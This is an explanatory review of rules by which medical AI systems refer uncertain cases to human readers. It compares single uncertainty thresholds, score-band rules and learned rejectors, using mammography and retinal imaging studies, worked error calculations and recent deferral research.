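# Transparency and robustness of simple threshold rules for referring cases to humans

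## How an AI system decides which cases to refer to a human

In selective referral, which machine-learning papers also call deferral, an AI system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human to decide. Most of the studies come from medical imaging, where specialists are scarce and a biopsy or later examination often shows whether the system or the human was right.

Breast cancer screening is a typical example. In the Netherlands, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center replayed 41,469 past exams from Utrecht to see how much of that work an AI model could take over. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the model estimated the probability of cancer for each exam and how uncertain that probability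 was. When the uncertainty was low, the probability alone determined whether the woman would return for further tests. When the uncertainty was high, the exam went to two radiologists as usual. The researchers chose the cut-offs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In the test half, the model decided 38% of exams, and the combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for radiologists without the model.

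Two cases show how such a system can succeed and fail. The model scored a 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer too low for recall, but its uncertainty was 0.86, high enough to send her exam to the radiologists, both of whom had flagged it at the time. It also scored a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer too low, but its uncertainty was 0.57, which counted as certain, so no radiologist would have looked at her exam. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed in this way.

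The reader is whoever decides the referred cases, here a pair of radiologists. Retained cases are those the AI decides alone, and the referral rate is the share it passes on, about 62% in Utrecht. Some tools use uncertainty only to give advice. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography tool that suggests radiologists rely on their own assessment when an exam falls in its "uncertain" zone. The radiologist still reads every exam, so the tool doesn't refer any cases.

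### Where the uncertainty score comes from

An uncertainty score, written u(x), is a number that the AI system gives a case x to express how unsure it is of its answer. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, computed such scores in several ways for a system meant to detect the eye disease glaucoma from photographs of the retina.

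The cheapest source is the softmax output. Softmax is the last step of most classifiers, and it turns the raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and look like probabilities. If s(x) is the softmax output for "disease", Wundram and Baumgartner's score is

u(x) = 1 − 2 · |s(x) − 0.5|

An output of 0.5 gives the highest uncertainty, 1, and an output of 0.95 gives 0.1. The weakness of this measure, as Verboom pointed out, is that deep networks tend to be overconfident.

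An ensemble is a set of networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Each network processes the same image, and the score is the spread of their outputs.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the network from just memorising its examples. If dropout stays on during use, repeated runs on one image give slightly different answers. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) applied this to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. For one healthy eye, the runs averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly answered "healthy". For another image, they averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly answered "diseased".

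A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for its weights instead of a single value for each. The system draws several sets of weights, runs the image through the network with each set, and again measures the spread of the outputs.

These methods do not all capture the same thing. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data (a noisy image, for instance), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model and its training. They use the total of the two as their score, because either can lead to a wrong answer. With p as the average predicted probability of disease, the total is the entropy

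u(x) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at 0.5. The distinction has a practical side. A reader may well recognise a rare sign that the model has never met, but an image too blurred for the model may be too blurred for the reader as well.

There is also no agreed best score. Leibig and colleagues found in 2017 that Monte Carlo dropout picked out errors reliably and that the ordinary softmax output did not. Wundram and Baumgartner found nearly the reverse. In their study, referring more cases by softmax score raised accuracy on the retained images, while referring more by Monte Carlo dropout lowered it. Differences in implementation may explain part of the conflict. Leibig and colleagues put dropout after every convolutional layer of their own networks, while Wundram and Baumgartner used it only once, near the end. Anyone adopting a referral rule therefore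 has to test the specific score it uses, not just the general type of score.

### From a score to a rule

A referral rule determines, from the information the system has about a case, whether the system refers it to a human. The rule is a function r, where r(x) = 1 if the system refers case x and r(x) = 0 if it retains the case.

The **threshold rule** refers a case when its uncertainty score is above one fixed number t:

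r(x) = 1 if u(x) > t, otherwise 0

Lowering the threshold t sends more cases to the human reader. Researchers usually study the rule by ranking test cases by uncertainty and referring a chosen share of the most uncertain. When Leibig and colleagues referred the most uncertain 20% of retina images, the network was right on at least 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% when they removed the same number at random. A clinic can't rank patients who haven't arrived yet, so it has to fix t in advance, and the share of cases it refers then varies with the cases that come in.

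The **score-band rule** works on the AI's score for the disease itself, s(x), and refers cases that fall between two cut-offs, a and b, fitted to data:

r(x) = 1 if a < s(x) < b, otherwise 0

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a rule with two cut-offs on German mammograms. The AI treated exams below the lower cut-off as normal and those above the upper one as suspicious, and the simulation used the radiologist's decision for those in between. A rule can also use only one cut-off. In a trial of 31,301 women (abstract on cancer.fr), the AI cleared mammograms that it classed as low-risk and could not decide the others.

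With the softmax score above, the threshold rule is a score-band rule whose band is always centred on 0.5. The condition u(x) > t is equivalent to s(x) lying between t/2 and 1 − t/2, so a threshold of 0.4 refers every case with an output between 0.2 and 0.8. The general score-band rule lets the designer set the two edges separately, which matters when a disease is rare or when a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. It also lets the designer take the reader into account. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) uses cases with a known AI score, clinicians' decision and true diagnosis to choose which scores to refer. Cases with all three, called reader data below, are much harder to obtain than images with only a diagnosis.

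The **learned rejector** is a model in its own right, trained on data about AI and reader errors to decide which cases to refer. It can be written as

r(x) = 1 if g(x) ≥ 0, otherwise 0

where g(x) is the trained model's estimate of how much better the reader will do than the AI. The formula looks as simple as the other two, but g may be a neural network that takes in the whole image and has millions of fitted weights. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a direct way to build one: train the classifier, train a second model to predict whether the reader will be right, and refer when the second reports more confidence than the first. The same paper argues for training classifier and rejector together, since a classifier that knows which cases the reader will take can specialise in the others. In many hospitals that is not an option, because the AI is a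 finished commercial product. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, therefore leave the classifier as it is and train only the rejector.

### The ideal rule

All of these rules are attempts to approximate one that nobody can apply directly. If every error counts the same and the reader's time is free, the system should refer a case when the reader's chance of being right on it exceeds the AI's:

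refer x if P(reader right | x) > P(AI right | x)

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the rule in this form, except that it sends ties to the reader. Soen and colleagues add a penalty, c, for each referral. The system then refers a case only when the reader's probability of being right exceeds the AI's by at least c. If c is 5 percentage points, for example, the system does not refer a case that the AI is 90% likely to get right and the reader 92% likely.

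A correctly placed threshold matches this ideal if the reader is equally accurate on every case and the uncertainty score ranks cases by the AI's chance of error.

Readers are more accurate on some cases than on others. Suppose that on one case the AI has a 70% chance of being right and the reader has a 90% chance. On a second case, a badly blurred image, the AI has a 60% chance and the reader has a 55% chance. The ideal rule refers the first case and leaves the second to the AI. A threshold on the AI's uncertainty cannot do this, because the AI is more uncertain about the second case, and any threshold low enough to refer the first would refer both. A learned rejector could separate them if its training data contained enough blurred images that readers had got wrong.

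### Counting the errors

Suppose an AI system working alone errs on 80 of 1,000 cases, and the 200 cases with the highest uncertainty scores contain 50 of those errors. A threshold rule refers those 200 cases to a human, who errs on 10% of them.

| Cases | Number | AI errors without referral | Errors with referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 800 | 30 | 30 (AI) |
| Referred | 200 | 50 | 20 (reader) |
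| All | 1,000 | 80 | 50 |

The referral rate is 20%. The retained error, which is the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps, is 30 in 800, or 3.75%. The system error counts AI errors on retained cases and reader errors on referred ones, and comes to 50 in 1,000, or 5%, against 8% without referral. In general,

system error = (1 − referral rate) × retained error + referral rate × reader error on referred cases

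which here gives 0.8 × 3.75% + 0.2 × 10% = 5%.

The gain depends as much on the reader as on the score. If the system had picked its 200 cases at random, they would have included about 16 AI errors. The reader would have replaced those with 20 errors, raising the system error to 8.4%. If the 200 uncertain cases were also hard for people, and the reader erred on a quarter of them, the reader would make 50 errors in place of the AI's 50. The system error would stay at 8%, although the retained error would still be 3.75%.

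Many studies, including those by Band and colleagues and by Wundram and Baumgartner, report only how the AI performs on the cases it retains. This result shows whether the score finds the AI's mistakes, but determining whether patients would be better off also requires the human reader's decisions on the referred cases. The mammography studies from Utrecht and Germany had those decisions on record.

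A single error rate also does not distinguish missed cancers from false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the Utrecht exams involved a cancer, so a system that called every mammogram normal would have had an error rate below 1%. Medical studies therefore usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the system catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. A system's operating point is the threshold in use, together with the error and referral or recall rates it produces.

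### When conditions change

An operating point holds for the conditions under which it was measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tuned on and the cases it now receives, and it can affect a referral rule in different ways.

New equipment, such as another make of scanner or camera, changes the images and therefore the scores, so a threshold of 0.4 may refer far more or far fewer cases than before. A new population changes how many patients have the disease, how severe it is and what else the images show. Equipment and population often change together. Band and colleagues, for example, took models trained on one collection of retina images and tested them on another from India, which had different patients, different devices and noisier pictures. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports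 that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British screening sites without influencing care, the scores had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

New readers change only the reader's chance of being right, which is one side of the ideal rule. The images and the AI's scores stay the same. A reader's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A threshold rule does not adjust to such changes and keeps referring the same cases, even if the reader now does worse on them than the AI would. A learned rejector reflects the old readers' strengths and weaknesses, so it may send new readers cases that require skills they do not have.

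Retuning means moving the threshold without changing the model that produces the score, and a large part of the threshold rule's appeal is that this is easy. A hospital can write the rule in one line, test it at a few settings and change it in an afternoon. However, the rule doesn't account for what the human reader is good at. A learned rejector does, but it needs reader data and is harder to inspect. The dispute is over whether a single threshold really is easier to audit, validate and reset when conditions change, and how much accuracy a learned rule must add to justify being less predictable.

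## The case for a single threshold

People who favour a single threshold argue mainly that it gives them control, and rarely claim that it gives the most accurate referrals. The decision about when to involve a human stays outside the model, where the people running it can read it and change it. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes such thresholds as "external and inspectable". An operator can write them down with the fallback rules, number each version and adjust them without changing the model's weights. This position is compatible with some learning, since the same paper also trains its model to answer "TBD" when a case needs a human. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes a threshold, which the operator can impose at any level after the model has answered, from an "I don't know" answer, which is behaviour the model has learned from its training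 data.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, argues that a threshold is practical because users can set one with only a finished model and a small set of test cases, which is all many of them have. Training a model to refer cases requires expert labels and retraining.

### Setting the threshold

The hospital first freezes the model, because any later change could change the scores. It then runs the model on held-out cases, which were not used in training and for which it has the true answers. It sorts these cases by uncertainty and calculates, for each possible threshold, how many the AI would keep and how many of those the AI would get wrong.

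Suppose the held-out cases are the 1,000 from the earlier example. If the readers have time for 20% of cases, the hospital sets t at the 201st highest score, so that the 200 cases above it go to a reader. If the hospital starts instead from an error limit, such as a retained error of at most 4%, it chooses the highest t that meets the limit, because a higher threshold refers fewer cases. Referring 200 cases would be enough, since that leaves 30 errors in the other 800, or 3.75%. If no threshold meets the limit, the AI should not decide any cases alone.

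The 3.75% error rate may be partly luck. Shen allows for this with the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the error rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 30 errors in 800 cases, the bound is about 5.1%. That figure holds if the hospital fixed the threshold before looking at the errors. If it tried 50 thresholds and picked one by its results, it has to divide the 5% among them, which raises the bound to about 6.3%. A hospital that wants to guarantee an error rate of at most 4% therefore has to refer more cases or test on a larger set.

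Such guarantees can be hard to obtain. Shen tested eleven small language models, which stated their confidence as a number, on school science questions and on questions about common misconceptions. Each threshold was based on 200 questions. With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had any threshold that qualified, and with a limit of 10% none did. The best model could answer 99.8% of the science questions on its own, with an error rate of 8.1%, but only 43.6% of the misconception questions, with an error rate of 14.2%.

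The last step is to record the threshold, along with the model version, the test cases and the expected error and referral rates.

The sorted list also helps the hospital decide how many cases are worth referring. Suppose the 300 most uncertain cases contain 62 of the AI's 80 errors, and the reader still errs on 10% of referred cases.

| Cases referred | AI errors among them | Retained error | Reader errors | System error |
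|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0% | 0 | 8.0% |
| 200 | 50 | 3.75% | 20 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 62 | 2.6% | 30 | 4.8% |

Referring the third hundred cases removes 12 AI errors but adds 10 by the reader. This increases the reader's workload by half and lowers the system error by only 0.2 points. A hospital that tracked only the error rate among retained cases, now 18 in 700, would think the extra work had achieved much more. Because the difference is small, a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm to accuracy, although it may waste a lot of the reader's time.

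### Four claims and what they depend on

The case for the threshold combines four claims, and each can fail separately.

**Anyone can state the rule in one line and apply it again to a past case.** If the hospital logs the score and the threshold for every case, an investigator can reconstruct any referral decision by comparing the two numbers. For the Utrecht woman whose cancer the AI would have missed, the log would show an uncertainty of 0.57, below the cut-off. If the hospital has not kept the score, rerunning the model may not reproduce it, because Monte Carlo dropout is random. The comparison also does not explain why the network produced 0.57.

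**There is only one quantity to validate.** Once the model is frozen, the threshold t is the only setting left, and one set of cases with known diagnoses gives the retained error at every value of t without readers having to look at the cases again. This validates only the AI's share of the work, because the system error also depends on how well readers do on the cases referred to them.

**A site can reset the threshold without retraining anything.** In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) name this as an advantage of thresholds in cascades, where a small model passes hard cases to a larger model instead of a human. When Wundram and Baumgartner tested learned rules, they had to train a new model for each referral rate. The learned rejectors that Jitkrittum and colleagues built avoid this drawback because they produce a score, and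 an operator can move the cut-off on that score just as easily. Moving the cut-off does not change what the rejector has learned about where the second decider does well. Resetting a plain threshold works only if the uncertainty score still ranks cases properly at the new site and the site has enough cases with known answers to choose a new value. Shen sets a separate threshold for each task because thresholds do not transfer between tasks.

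Nobody fitted the rule to a reader's decisions, so it cannot have learned a reader's habits unless readers helped produce the labels. Clinicians graded the retina images that Leibig and colleagues used in 2017, and a network trained on such grades may copy the graders' habits. Using biopsy results as labels reduces that problem.

The fourth claim also assumes that ignoring the reader does little harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the AI's true chance of being right is optimal at every referral rate if ranking cases by that chance gives the same order as ranking them by the AI's advantage over the second decider. This condition holds for a reader who is equally accurate on all cases, and it can also hold for one who finds the AI's hard cases harder. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on one case and the reader 96%, while on another the AI is right 70% of the time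 and the reader 85%. The second case is the one to refer, even though the reader is less accurate on it, because referral raises accuracy by 15 percentage points rather than 1. In their image experiments, learned rules gained little over a threshold when the second model had general training, and more when it specialized in dogs.

### Early work in medical imaging

The approach entered medical imaging when deep networks for diagnosis usually had no measure of their own uncertainty. In 2017 Leibig and colleagues trained networks on 35,126 public retina images to detect diabetic retinopathy, then tested their dropout-based uncertainty score on 53,576 more. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For detecting even mild disease, the AUC rose from 0.889 with no referrals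 to 0.908 with the most uncertain 20% referred and 0.918 with 30%. On 1,200 images from a separate collection, referring 30% raised it from 0.936 to 0.968.

The method needed no examples labelled "uncertain", yet it picked out some cases that a doctor would also have found doubtful. At an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients whose two eyes had conflicting diagnoses, compared with about 8% of the retained images. However, when the researchers gave the networks everyday photographs, the uncertainty scores overlapped with those for retina images, so a threshold could not reliably catch an image that was not of an eye. The researchers also measured performance only on the retained images.

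Leibig and colleagues' 2022 German mammography study evaluated the whole system. It drew on 1,193,197 exams from eight screening sites. The researchers used six sites to develop the AI and kept the other two for an external test, which included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams.

| External test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
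| AI with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall, but it improved the result when it decided only the exams it was confident about. It correctly cleared 63.0% of exams as normal. Other pairs of cut-offs on the same model gave operating points ranging from 86.8% sensitivity and 95.9% specificity to 93.3% sensitivity and 91.0% specificity. A screening programme could choose among them without retraining the model.

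The study is indirect evidence for a single threshold, though. Its score-band rule has two cut-offs, which the researchers chose using radiologists' decisions as well as the AI's scores. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, and the data left out cancers that screening had missed. Vara, the Berlin company where Leibig and several co-authors worked, funded the study.

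### The older argument for simple rules

The preference for simple rules is older than deep learning. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared regression, which fits a weight to each predictor, with giving every predictor the same weight. He used the test scores, grades and college selectivity of 111 graduate students to predict how professors would later rate them. Predictions with equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, while regression weights fitted on half of the students gave a correlation of 0.38 on the other half.

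Dawes had figures for both equal and fitted weights in four studies, and equal weights did better in three. The exception had the most data, with 861 psychiatric patients. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights.

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that each use only one attribute. On 14 of 16 data sets, these rules were on average 3.1 percentage points less accurate than the decision trees of C4, a leading program of the time. On the other two they were much less accurate, scoring 67.6% against C4's 99.2% on one and 81.0% against 97.5% on the other.

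In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that conditions change before a complex model's advantage can be used. He compared a simple linear rule with a decision tree on loans from a British bank, building both on customers from the first 5,000. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have had complete outcomes for the first 5,000 customers until around then, and could not have used the tree while its lead was greatest.

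Hand also found that, on each of ten data sets, a linear rule achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class. On one of them it achieved 91%, but its error rate was still 8.3%, compared with 1.4% for the best method. A sixfold difference in errors would matter a great deal in medicine. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, a reply to Hand, recommends starting with the simplest rule and adding complexity only if that rule proves unacceptable. On one data set, adding a second question to a decision tree raised accuracy from 66.1% to 86.9%. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objects that overhyped methods can still be real progress.

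This argument applies to referral best where it concerns scarce data and changing conditions. Reader data are expensive, and readers come and go, so a rejector with many fitted weights faces the same problems as Dawes's regressions and Hand's tree. The rest of the argument applies less well. Dawes's equal-weight rules combined information simply, but they used every predictor that experts thought relevant, whereas a threshold rule leaves out the reader. His results therefore support a simple rule that includes the reader at least as strongly as they support a threshold rule. The system as a whole isn't simple either, because a deep network still produces the score.

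### Does the score rank the errors?

Critics usually start by questioning the assumption behind a single threshold, that the AI is more likely to be wrong on cases with higher uncertainty scores. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy on the retained cases: there must be no "inversion zone", a band of scores in which the AI does better than on the cases it is more confident about. For example, the AI might be right on 97% of cases with uncertainty between 0.2 and 0.4, but on only 90% of those below 0.2. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 would then send the human reader the cases the AI handles better, and accuracy on the retained cases would fall to 90%.

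Such inversions occurred when Doku tested a film recommendation system whose confidence depended on how many past ratings it had. On ratings from a later period, raising the threshold reduced accuracy at three steps, as many as when the system dropped cases at random. Basing confidence on disagreement within an ensemble or on the age of the ratings reduced the number of such steps to one or two. Doku still prefers a confidence threshold to a classifier trained to spot exceptional cases, because the AUC of such a classifier fell from 0.71 to about 0.62 on new data.

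Shen's language models often failed the same test. The probability that a model stated less confidence in a randomly chosen wrong answer than in a randomly chosen right one ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly but scored only 0.51 on this measure. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match actual error rates, does not help. Shen proves that any adjustment that keeps the cases in the same order leaves the available combinations of error and referral rate unchanged, so if the order is wrong, the operator needs a different score.

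## The case for learning when to refer

Even an uncertainty score that ranks the AI's errors perfectly can send the wrong cases to a human, because it doesn't account for how well the human would handle them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and therefore passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, when the doctor knows a disease well, the model should refer cases of it more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

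Supporters of learned rejectors conclude that a referral rule has to learn from records of both the AI and the reader.

### Two types of case with one uncertainty score

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases that all have the same uncertainty score, the AI errs on 20%. The reader errs on 5% of the 500 type A cases and 30% of the 500 type B cases, and has time for only 500 cases.

A threshold cannot distinguish the two types and would refer either all 1,000 cases or none. The hospital therefore has to pick 500 at random, which on average gives 250 of each type. A learned rule that can distinguish the types refers all the type A cases.

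| Cases referred | AI errors | Reader errors | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 250 of each type (threshold) | 100 | 87.5 | 187.5 |
| 500 of type A (learned rule) | 100 | 25 | 125 |

More reader time would not close the gap. Referring all 1,000 cases leaves 175 errors, because the reader then also decides the type B cases, which the AI handles better.

The learned rule doesn't have to be perfect. If four in five of the cases it refers are type A, 150 errors remain. If only two in five are, 200 remain, and the hospital has used its reader's time without any benefit. The argument therefore holds only if readers' accuracy varies this much between types and a model can recognise the type before the reader has looked at the case.

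### From rejection to deferral

Rejection learning, which goes back to work by Chow in 1957, lets a machine learning model decline to answer, with a fixed penalty each time. If the penalty is c for declining and 1 for an error, the model's best policy is a threshold rule under which it answers whenever its chance of being right is at least 1 − c.

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the decision-maker's actual answer, where a loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. With r = 1 for a referred case and r = 0 for a retained one, the two costs per case are

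rejection: (1 − r) × AI loss + r × fixed penalty

deferral: (1 − r) × AI loss + r × reader loss

With this change, training aims at the accuracy of the whole system. Madras and colleagues had no suitable records of real decisions, so they simulated the decision-maker with a second neural network that had extra information. One test used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. The researchers made the decision-maker unreliable on defendants younger than average by flipping its answers with a probability of 30%, which left it less accurate overall than the model.

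The model that learned to defer referred more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. Madras and colleagues found that the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the model. Roughly the first 40% of referrals raised accuracy, whereas under ordinary rejection the first 10% were hardly more useful than the last 10%.

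They had also built a simpler version with two cut-offs on the model's score, in effect a score-band rule. They did not use it in this test because a rule that uses only the score cannot account for a decision-maker who does worse on one group of people.

The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a judge is biased against a group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases, even when it is uncertain about them. A threshold on uncertainty could instead send the judge more of them.

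### How the training works

Madras and colleagues' formulation of deferral was hard to train. When other researchers trained a model on photographs with their own version of the loss, it learned never to refer. The model's loss on the training images fell towards zero as it memorised them, while the reader's loss did not change, so referral never looked worthwhile.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a different loss in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Each of their training cases consists of an image x, the true answer y and the reader's answer m. The training uses m only to check whether the reader was right, so it makes no difference which wrong answer a reader gave.

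The next step is to add a "refer" output to the classifier. A network that distinguishes "healthy" from "diseased" then has three outputs instead of the usual two, and after softmax they add up to 1. The system refers a case when the "refer" output is at least as large as each of the others.

Ideally, training would minimise the system's errors directly. But the number of errors changes in jumps, and a tiny adjustment to the network's weights usually changes no decision at all, so the count gives the training no direction to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) puts it, "serves as a proxy" for the real one. For a single case, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is

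loss = −log p(y) − [reader right] × log p(refer)

where p(y) is the output for the true answer, p(refer) is the output for referral, and the bracket is 1 if the reader was right and 0 otherwise.

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it is small when the network's output for the true answer is high. The second term is small when the output for "refer" is high, and it applies only to cases that the reader got right. On those cases the two terms compete, because the outputs sum to 1. On cases that the reader got wrong, only the first term applies, and raising the "refer" output leaves less for the true answer.

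Let a be the chance that the most likely diagnosis is correct and q the chance that the reader is right. Over many similar cases, the average loss is lowest when the output for that diagnosis is a/(1 + q) and the output for "refer" is q/(1 + q). The denominators are the same, so the output for "refer" is larger exactly when q is larger than a, which is when the ideal rule refers the case.

For type A cases, a is 0.80 and q is 0.95. The outputs settle at 0.41 for the diagnosis and 0.49 for "refer", so the system refers the case. For type B, where q is 0.70, they settle at 0.47 and 0.41, so the system keeps the case. Statisticians call a surrogate consistent if minimising it leads to the ideal rule, as it does here. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the answer.

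Mozannar and Sontag ranked cases by the "refer" output minus the largest other output, then referred enough of the top-ranked cases to meet a chosen referral rate.

Reader data don't have to come from the person who will take the referred cases. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling decisions from many people, reasoning that people often make similar mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag tried to use fewer human decisions. In one experiment they had human answers for only 5,000 training images. They trained a model on those answers to predict when a person would err, then used its predictions to fill in the missing reader data for another 50,000 images.

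### Training together or afterwards

The surrogate above trains the classifier and the rejector together. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the benefit with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate healthy from diseased cases with a straight line. No single line works for both groups, so a classifier trained alone does badly on each. If the reader is good at the first group, joint training can fit the line to the second group and train the rejector to refer the first.

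On 200 sets of artificial data, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training a classifier and a model of the reader separately. It achieved this gain only with a setting that made the classifier ignore every case the reader had got right, so the classifier may be of little use on those cases when no reader is available.

Alternatively, the hospital can train the rejector on a frozen model. It runs the AI on its reader data and gives each case a value: +1 if only the AI was right, −1 if only the reader was, and 0 if both were right or both wrong. It then trains a model to predict this value from the information available before referral, and refers the cases with the lowest predictions. Soen and colleagues include this method in their comparison.

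Many cases are uninformative because the AI and the reader are both right or both wrong. If they make their errors independently, exactly one of them is right on only 23% of type A cases, or 115 in 500. The rejector has to learn the reader's 15-point advantage from those 115 cases, which is one reason it needs so much reader data.

The results of Soen and colleagues' experiments also depended heavily on the second decider, which was another neural network. On clean data, a plain confidence threshold did about as well as the learned rules, but it did extremely badly on skin images when the second network had specialised in some of the diagnoses. The method with values of +1, 0 and −1 did well on the skin images, but failed in the corresponding test on tissue images, possibly because it had overfitted.

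### The early accuracy results

Mozannar and Sontag's results from 2020 are a common starting point for claims that learning pays. Most of their readers were simulated.

| Task | Reader | Gain from joint training, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | Simulated; always right on some classes, guesses on the rest | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | Simulated; 94% right on some classes, guesses on the rest | 1.6 |
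| CIFAR-10H, photographs with human labels | Drawn at random from about 50 people's answers | 1.2 |
| Hate speech in tweets | Simulated; accuracy depends on dialect | About 0.5 |

For the first two tasks, the gains are averages over several simulated readers. The hate-speech figure is for one of three readers, and the methods performed similarly with all three.

The baseline, which the authors call "Confidence", is itself a learned rejector, built from separately trained models of the task and the reader, so none of these figures compares a learned rule with a threshold. The table shows the benefit of joint over separate training, which was much larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the baseline 62.3%.

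A test on chest X-rays compared joint training with a plain threshold and the "Confidence" baseline. The simulated reader was always right when the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Averaged over all referral rates, joint training raised the system's AUC by 0.007 to 0.027 over the "Confidence" baseline, depending on the finding, and by roughly twice as much over the threshold.

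Some of this lead did not come from the reader's strengths. When the researchers made the reader 70% accurate on every image, the threshold caught up with the "Confidence" baseline, as theory predicts, but joint training was still ahead of both by 0.001 to 0.024. Joint training must have produced a better classifier for the retained cases, or a better ranking of them.

In the hate-speech test, the "Confidence" baseline also produced less fair results than the classifier alone. The classifier's false positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated reader who was equally accurate on both groups, the difference was 0.03. Combining the classifier and the reader through the baseline raised the difference to 0.449.

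### Results with real radiologists

The strongest recent evidence comes from *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026), which compared several referral rules at equal review budgets. It used the recorded decisions of five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. For each radiologist, the researchers took the majority vote of the other four as the truth.

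Their own rule estimates how much a radiologist's review would raise the chance of a correct answer. Suppose the AI gives a 40% probability of disease and so answers "healthy". From past data, the rule estimates a 40% chance that the radiologist will say "diseased", which would raise the probability of disease to 80%. Switching the answer would then raise the chance of being right from 20% to 80%. Since this happens 40% of the time, the review adds an average of 0.4 × 60, or 24 percentage points. The AI is less certain about a case with a 49% probability of disease, but if the radiologist's answer could only move that to 45% or 53%, with equal chances, the review would add just 3 points.

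The table gives the gain in accuracy over no review, in percentage points, when all errors count equally.

| Share reviewed | Random choice | Uncertainty threshold | Reader-aware score | Learned rejector (logistic) | Learned rejector (small tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 20.2 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 24.9 | 32.5 |

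Taking account of the reader added 2 points at a 20% budget. But the conventional learned rejector did worse than the threshold at every budget, and worse than random choice at the three smallest. This rejector was a logistic model trained to predict when review would help. Replacing it with a small decision tree recovered most of the loss. Each rule had only 280 training cases, so the form of the model mattered a lot.

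The lead over the threshold was smaller in a wider test with six AI models and eight radiologists. It was 0.9 points at a 20% budget and almost zero at 5%.

Accounting for the seriousness of different errors sometimes mattered more than accounting for the reader. When Shah and colleagues gave a correctly detected disease five times the value of a correctly cleared patient, the AI's best cut-off for calling disease moved from 50% to about 17%. A simple rule that selected the cases closest to the new cut-off for review, without reader data, then did nearly as well as the reader-aware score at budgets up to 20%, and slightly better at 50%. The ordinary uncertainty score, still centred on 50%, did much worse.

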